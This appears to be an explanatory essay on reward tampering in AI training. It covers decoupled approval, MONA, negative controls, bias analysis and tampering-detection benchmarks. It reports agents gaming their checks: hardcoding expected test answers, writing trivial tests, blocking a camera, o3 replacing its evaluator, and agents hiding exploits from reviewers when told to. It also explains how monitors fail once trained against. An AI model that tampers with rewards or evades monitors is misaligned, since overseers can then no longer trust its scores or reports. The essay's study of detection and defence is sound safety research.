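The last term splits into two averages because c depends on the action taken, and the agent drew k independently of that action. E[g(k)] is 0 because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so no change can make every action more likely. This leaves the average update the agent would have received without corruption.

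Random assignment in a medical trial works similarly. Behaviour still affects the measurement error, but the designers now compare the actions the agent asks about, which randomisation makes independent of the error. The error is therefore nondifferential for this comparison, though like other random errors it reduces precision. In the example, the ratings for each action have a standard deviation of 5, so each action would need about 200 ratings before the gap of 1 was twice its standard error.

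The proof holds only if the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. If tampering instead replaced every rating with 10, the averages in the example would be 5.5 for working and 5 for tampering. The gap would shrink but keep its sign, as it does with an imperfect checker whose J is above 0.

Self-aggrandizing actions, as Uesato and colleagues call them, are more dangerous. They raise only their own ratings, as when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. Suppose work is rated 1, and tampering adds 10 to ratings of tampering but nothing to ratings of work. If the agent tampers half the time, tampering gets an average rating of 5, so training reinforces it. If the agent tampers only 5% of the time, the average is 0.5, and training makes tampering rarer still. Training reinforces tampering only when the agent does it more than 10% of the time.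 Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method may be safe if these actions are rare enough at the start, but they haven't proved it.

The supervisor also has a harder job, because rating an action that never happened means imagining its consequences.

### A reward made of blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Most simulations deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't touch, but REALab stores it as the distance between two blocks in the same room as the agent. The agent can push the blocks or carry them away. Depending on which block it moves, it falsifies either a single reading or every reading from then on.

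In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could open a door to reach a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the value read from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the value the feedback system had written. The experiments used policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly, and Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

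| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards, protected from the agent | 6% | 14.8 |

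The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Much of the improvement came before decoupling was added, from replacing rewards with approval and having the agent consider only the rating for its next action. These agents collected apples and tampered only when their route took them close to the blocks. Decoupling reduced tampering by about another 12 to 14 percentage points. Combined with policy gradients, it brought tampering down to the level of the agent with protected rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably did so by accident.

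Uesato and colleagues say that the assumption behind their proof doesn't strictly hold in REALab, so the method worked somewhat outside the conditions the proof covers. But they ran each version only twice, and the ratings came from a neural network instead of human supervisors. The network had already learned to do the same task well by training with protected rewards. Its ratings didn't account for tampering, which makes the test harder in one respect, but the agent couldn't flatter or mislead it.

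### Rewarding one step at a time

The approval agents left the blocks alone when they were far away because reaching them would have taken several steps with no immediate benefit. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, relies on this short-sightedness. Farquhar and colleagues define it by changing what each action can earn:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

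MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still follow a long plan if the overseer can see the point of each step, but training never reinforces a step because of what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues use the incentive test from *Agent Incentives* to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it can still have an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step.

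In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. As in the grid world, the first action helps determine the reward function for the second. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to write a program that passed. Its observed reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a hidden set of good tests. Both methods used the same ratings, so the difference came from which steps each reward could reinforce.

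MONA also worked in the loan experiment, where the model's decisions stopped depending on nationality. In a third experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned further ahead learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice. Heath (2026) repeated this experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and found that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with ideal approval led to none.

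MONA's success depends heavily on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision. The agent learned to convey nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. An approval that depends on what happens later reopens the path that MONA was meant to close, so the overseer has to judge a plan without seeing how it turns out.

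When Heath replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from data, the best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ideal version. A low rate of tampering therefore isn't enough to show that a method works, since an agent that does nothing doesn't tamper either.

Even with good approval, MONA can't prevent a cheat that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought current systems probably didn't need MONA.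 Less than six months later, METR described o3 replacing its own evaluator, although MONA would have helped there only if the cheating took several steps.

### Removing the incentive but not the effect

Blinding and the AI designs act at different points in the chain

behaviour → measurement error → observed reward → training

Blinding blocks one path by which the agent's behaviour influences the error in its reward. Decoupled approval and MONA leave that influence in place and change how training uses the reward. This can be enough to train a good policy, but the reward may still be a poor measure of the policy's quality.

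In the example with two actions, the ratings the agent receives average 5.5 when it tampers half the time. As decoupled approval gradually teaches it to work every time, the average falls to 1, so a designer who watched only the ratings would think the training had failed.

The accidental tampering in REALab is another example of an effect without an incentive. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback working. They recommend measuring both the corruption and the true score and comparing each with a baseline agent's.

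An agent may also tamper when its current training gives it no incentive to, perhaps because it once imitated solutions that included cheats, as the models in *Countdown-Code* did. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, and that a model may cheat for other reasons.

Blocking the effect but leaving the incentive is also unstable. Designers could encrypt the reward process or lock the agent out of it, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences would hold as agents become more capable. In the loan experiment, the model's second step could read only the rewritten application, but with ordinary training the model learned to get past this barrier. With MONA, the same barrier held because the agent gained nothing by breaking it.

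## How can error that depends on the agent be detected or bounded?

Designers who can't rule out tampering can still look for signs of it, even if they rarely see the true outcome. Epidemiologists, who often work with records they can't verify, check whether a treatment appears to affect outcomes it can't affect, calculate how large an error would have to be to overturn a result, and compare several measurements of the same thing. They developed these methods for treatments that don't adapt to being studied, whereas an agent in training does.

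### Outcomes the policy can't affect

A negative control outcome is one that the treatment does not affect but that is open to the same bias as the outcome of interest. If the data show an effect anyway, it must come from bias or chance. Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who repeat an experiment without its key ingredient and expect nothing to happen, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026).

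Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, apply this to the familiar path A → U_Y → Y*. One of their examples is a study that found more diabetes among people who started statins. These people may simply have seen their doctors more often and had more blood tests. The study's investigators used peptic ulcers as a negative control. If W is having an ulcer and W* is a recorded ulcer, the graph contains

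A → U → Y*

A → U → W*

with no arrow from A to W. More recorded ulcers among statin users would therefore suggest that U, the closer medical attention, was affecting the records.

But ulcers usually cause symptoms that send people to a doctor, while screening finds many cases of diabetes before symptoms appear. Comparing ulcer rates could show that statin users seek care more readily, but not that doctors screen them more. Núñez and Matthews therefore consider ulcers only a partly effective control. Another study used bone fractures as a control for high blood potassium, which usually shows up only in a blood test. People with fractures tend to get emergency care whatever drug they take, so fractures are almost useless for detecting extra blood tests, and another laboratory value would have been a better control.

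A designer could build a similar control for a coding agent. Suppose a grader reads the agent's code and its written account of each job. Each job also includes a module that the agent can't edit, and the grader judges whether that module works. The designer gives the same 200 modules to an old and a new version of the agent. If the grader passes 110 modules for the old version and 142 for the new one, the modules can't explain the gap of 16 percentage points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap is more than three standard errors. The new version's accounts probably make the grader more lenient.

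Finding no gap would be weaker evidence. The new version might tamper only with the tests for its own program, which would leave the locked module's grade unchanged, just as extra blood tests leave fractures unchanged. With 20 modules per version, a true gap of 16 points would be only about one standard error. Two biases could also cancel out, for example if persuasive accounts raised the grades but the grader distrusted the new version. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn about such cancellation and add that a control may react to a bias other than the one researchers are looking for.

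The modules also would not reveal a grader that was equally lenient with both versions. To detect biases that make effects look smaller, Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls, where the true effect is known and not zero. The designer could repair some of the locked modules and check whether the grader scores them higher.

Sometimes researchers can use the main outcome as its own control by measuring it before the treatment can have worked. Vaccine researchers have compared COVID-19 rates in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies form. The designer could have the grader score the program before the agent's first edit, alongside the agent's plan for the job. This keeps the grader and the question the same, but it misses anything the agent does later. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, a 2026 paper, recommends choosing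 a control in which the bias occurs at the same time as in the main outcome. For an agent, that means measuring both at the same stage of training and with the same version of the grader.

Tasks that nobody can complete honestly, like those in ImpossibleBench, also work as controls, because the true success rate is zero under every policy. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three coding agents on 154 programming problems, nine of which had tests that rejected some valid answers. A few of the nine were nearly impossible to pass honestly. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI wrote the expected answers into their programs on four, three and two of the nine, respectively, but each did so on at most 2.1% of the other 145.

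With enough controls, researchers can also adjust for typical bias. Bots and colleagues describe a method in which Schuemie and colleagues used dozens of negative controls to estimate how far results in a dataset tend to stray from zero. Suppose the new policy appears to lead by 0.05 on average across many controls, with a standard deviation of 0.04 after allowing for chance. It leads by 0.08 on the real outcome, with a standard error of 0.02. Without the controls, this lead is four standard errors from zero. With them, it is

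(0.08 − 0.05) / √(0.04² + 0.02²) = 0.67

standard errors from what bias alone would typically produce, which is unremarkable. This helps only if the controls have the same kinds of bias as the real outcome, and it makes real improvements harder to detect.

Researchers often don't justify that assumption. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which 43.5% didn't specify the bias the control was meant to detect and only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias.

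### How wrong would the checker have to be?

Quantitative bias analysis is a way to work out how a result would change under different assumptions about error. In Hernán and Cole's invented study, the records show liver problems in 9% of statin users and 5% of other patients, a ratio of 1.8. If nobody recorded a false case, the true ratio is

1.8 × (share of cases found in other patients / share found in statin users)

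The apparent harm disappears if physicians find 1.8 times as large a share of cases among statin users as among non-users, such as 90% against 50%. Someone who knows the clinics can judge whether so large a difference is plausible.

Correcting for error can increase the bias if the analyst wrongly assumes that the error is the same in both groups. If an analyst assumes that physicians find 70% of cases in each group, the corrected rates are 12.9% and 7.1%. The difference grows from 4 to 5.7 percentage points, although the true difference is zero. Fiedler found the same problem with corrections for language-model judges.

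The two policies that scored 0.74 and 0.66 suit this kind of analysis. Suppose the designer doesn't know that one of them tampers. An audit of the checker on the policy that scored 0.66 found sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, so that policy's true success rate is about 0.70. Nobody has audited the checker on the policy that scored 0.74. The next table gives the true success rate of that unaudited policy under different assumptions.

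| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.95 | Sensitivity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The conclusion flips wherever the figure is below 0.70. Setting the two success rates equal gives the specificity at which this happens:

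specificity = (0.70 × sensitivity − 0.44) / 0.30

This is 0.63 if the sensitivity is 0.90, 0.75 if it is 0.95 and 0.87 if it is 1.00. A designer who thinks the policy might have raised the checker's false-positive rate from 10% to 40% shouldn't trust the ranking. If every combination of error rates within the table's range were equally likely, the policy with the higher score would be worse 70% of the time. The 70% figure depends heavily on the range, so the designer should choose the range before seeing the result.

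The table also shows why it is risky to examine errors one at a time. Raising only the sensitivity to 0.95 leaves the policy at 0.75, and lowering only the specificity to 0.70 leaves it at 0.73, so it stays ahead either way. Making both changes lowers it to 0.68. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* makes the same argument about medical studies, where researchers commonly correct for confounding, selection and measurement error separately. It recommends a single estimate that corrects for all three.

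An audit of the first policy will usually leave some uncertainty too. If the checker's sensitivity and specificity for each policy could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, the true success rate could be between 0.64 and 0.76 for the policy that scored 0.66, and between 0.74 and 0.86 for the other. These ranges overlap, so modest differences in the checker's accuracy between the policies could reverse their order. If the designer assumed that sensitivity and specificity were the same for both policies, no values with J above 0 would reverse the order, so the analysis would look reassuring however much the policy had tampered.

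A designer can also get a lower bound by checking only work that passed:

true success rate ≥ observed success rate × share of passes that are genuine

The bound ignores successes that the checker rejected, so it doesn't depend on the checker's sensitivity. If people examined 55 random passes from the policy that scored 0.74 and found them all genuine, the designer could be about 95% confident that the policy's true success rate was at least 0.70. In the original example, only 38 of every 74 passes were genuine, so even five checks would very probably reveal a false one. The bound fails if the agent can also fool the people who examine the passes.

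### Comparing several measurements

Medical outcomes differ in how easy they are to miss. Núñez and Matthews rank them from death, which extra monitoring doesn't make more likely to be noticed, to symptoms such as headaches, which only the patient can report. Suppose a drug appears to cause diabetes when doctors count every diagnosis, but not when they count only emergencies caused by very high blood sugar. This suggests that the drug leads to more testing, although it might instead cause only mild diabetes.

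Latent class methods can fail when one act of tampering corrupts several measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, introduces four datasets for this case, in which several measurements can all be positive even though the true outcome is negative. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where some examples are fake positives. The detection methods are not given the true outcomes in the untrusted part.

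| Dataset | Measurements | True outcome | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks of what a simulated vault contains | Whether the diamond is still there | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would find in three inspections | Whether an AI in the story made its target profit | Better than simple methods, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Whether the original text met a condition | Better than simple methods, but well below what true labels allow |
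| Function correctness | The results of several tests | Whether a program is correct | No better than simple methods |

The score of 0.93 is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so random guessing would score 0.5. To build the detector, the researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They trained the probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones where the measurements disagreed, because disagreement often means that an attempt at tampering failed. They then applied the probe to examples where every measurement was positive, hoping that successful tampering would produce internal activity similar to that of failed tampering.

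A second probe learned to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. It scored 0.91 on the diamonds. In the paper's main account, no method came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but a summary table lists four that did.

The first probe failed in one variation, where the researchers added a note to each story on whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe had apparently learned to predict whether the overseer would notice tampering instead of whether there was any. Such a probe could still detect clumsy tampering, but it would miss tampering that the overseer doesn't notice.

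Later work has used more realistic tampering or other detectors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also looked for unusual internal activity. Their detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be useful when little is at stake.

Most recent studies instead compare an agent's score with a second measurement. Gabor and colleagues compared hidden tests, a detector for edited test files and language-model judges. On ordinary problems the best judges made no known mistakes, though there were only 12 real cases across all the problems. Hidden tests missed three incomplete solutions and flagged a few honest solutions that failed a single test. The edit detector flagged Gemini for deleting test files after it had solved the problem. People reviewed what these methods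 flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so they could have overlooked tampering that every method missed.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and recomputed each agent's score on both public and hidden data. Two language models then judged whether any improvement was genuine. Reward-hacking rates for the seven agents ranged from 21% to 76%. A Kimi model had the lowest rate, partly because it didn't engage with the task in some runs. Excluding those runs raises its rate to 47%.

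In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks without asking them to cheat. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research, where they had more control over the evidence for their own success, but in 2.9% of attempts to build a specific program.

In a second experiment, the researchers allowed cheating and asked three language models to review the submitted code and scores. The reviewers missed 33 of 505 confirmed cases of cheating (6.5%) and flagged none of the 102 honest submissions. But other language models, which also saw the results of independent reruns, had helped confirm these cases. An exploit that both groups missed wouldn't be among the 505. If there were 50 such exploits, the true miss rate would be 83 out of 555, or 15%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that shared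 blind spots could make the 6.5% figure too low.

### When a check becomes part of training

If training penalises an agent whenever a check flags it, the agent may learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that the check misses. The check gives the same result in both cases.

Suppose a designer has 100 candidate policies. Eighty are honest, 18 tamper in ways that a check detects, and two tamper in ways that it doesn't. Discarding the 18 that the check detects reduces the share that tamper from 20% to 2.4%. But running the check again on the remaining 82 policies provides no new information, because it can't detect the two that still tamper. If the designer then chooses the policy with the highest reward, it may well be one of those two.

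This is selection on a collider:

tampering → flag ← how visible the tampering is

Any tampering that remains among unflagged policies is mostly the less visible kind. Reinforcement learning can gradually have the same effect, and may also produce kinds of tampering that no policy showed at the start.

Agents can adapt to a check even without further training. When Huang and colleagues told agents to avoid detection and gave them the reviewers' verdicts, the number of model–task pairs with an undetected exploit rose from 7 to 56 over five rounds.

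The 2023 benchmarks didn't test this, because their examples came from templates and language models, not from an agent in training, and hadn't been adapted to the detectors. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that their best probe is trained on examples of failed tampering, and an agent trained to avoid suspicion will produce few of them. They suggest that people could write such examples, or that researchers could train a separate model to tamper in a safe environment.

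Negative controls have the same weakness. If the designer penalised the coding agent for any gap on the locked modules, the gap might close because the agent had stopped influencing the grader, or because it now influenced the grader only when its own code was being graded. Quantitative bias analysis gives an agent no check to pass, but its assumptions can go out of date. A range for specificity that was plausible before training may be much too narrow afterwards.

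Designers can keep a check useful by leaving it out of training. Huang and colleagues recommend using metrics the agent doesn't control and recomputing results on data chosen to expose likely exploits. A separate monitor can also show when the training monitor has stopped working. If the training monitor reports a much larger fall in tampering than the separate one does, the designer should suspect that the agent has learned to satisfy the training monitor. The second monitor needs different weaknesses, or the agent may have learned to satisfy both. It also has to stay out of training, and a designer who keeps retraining the agent until the second monitor finds nothing is training against that monitor too.
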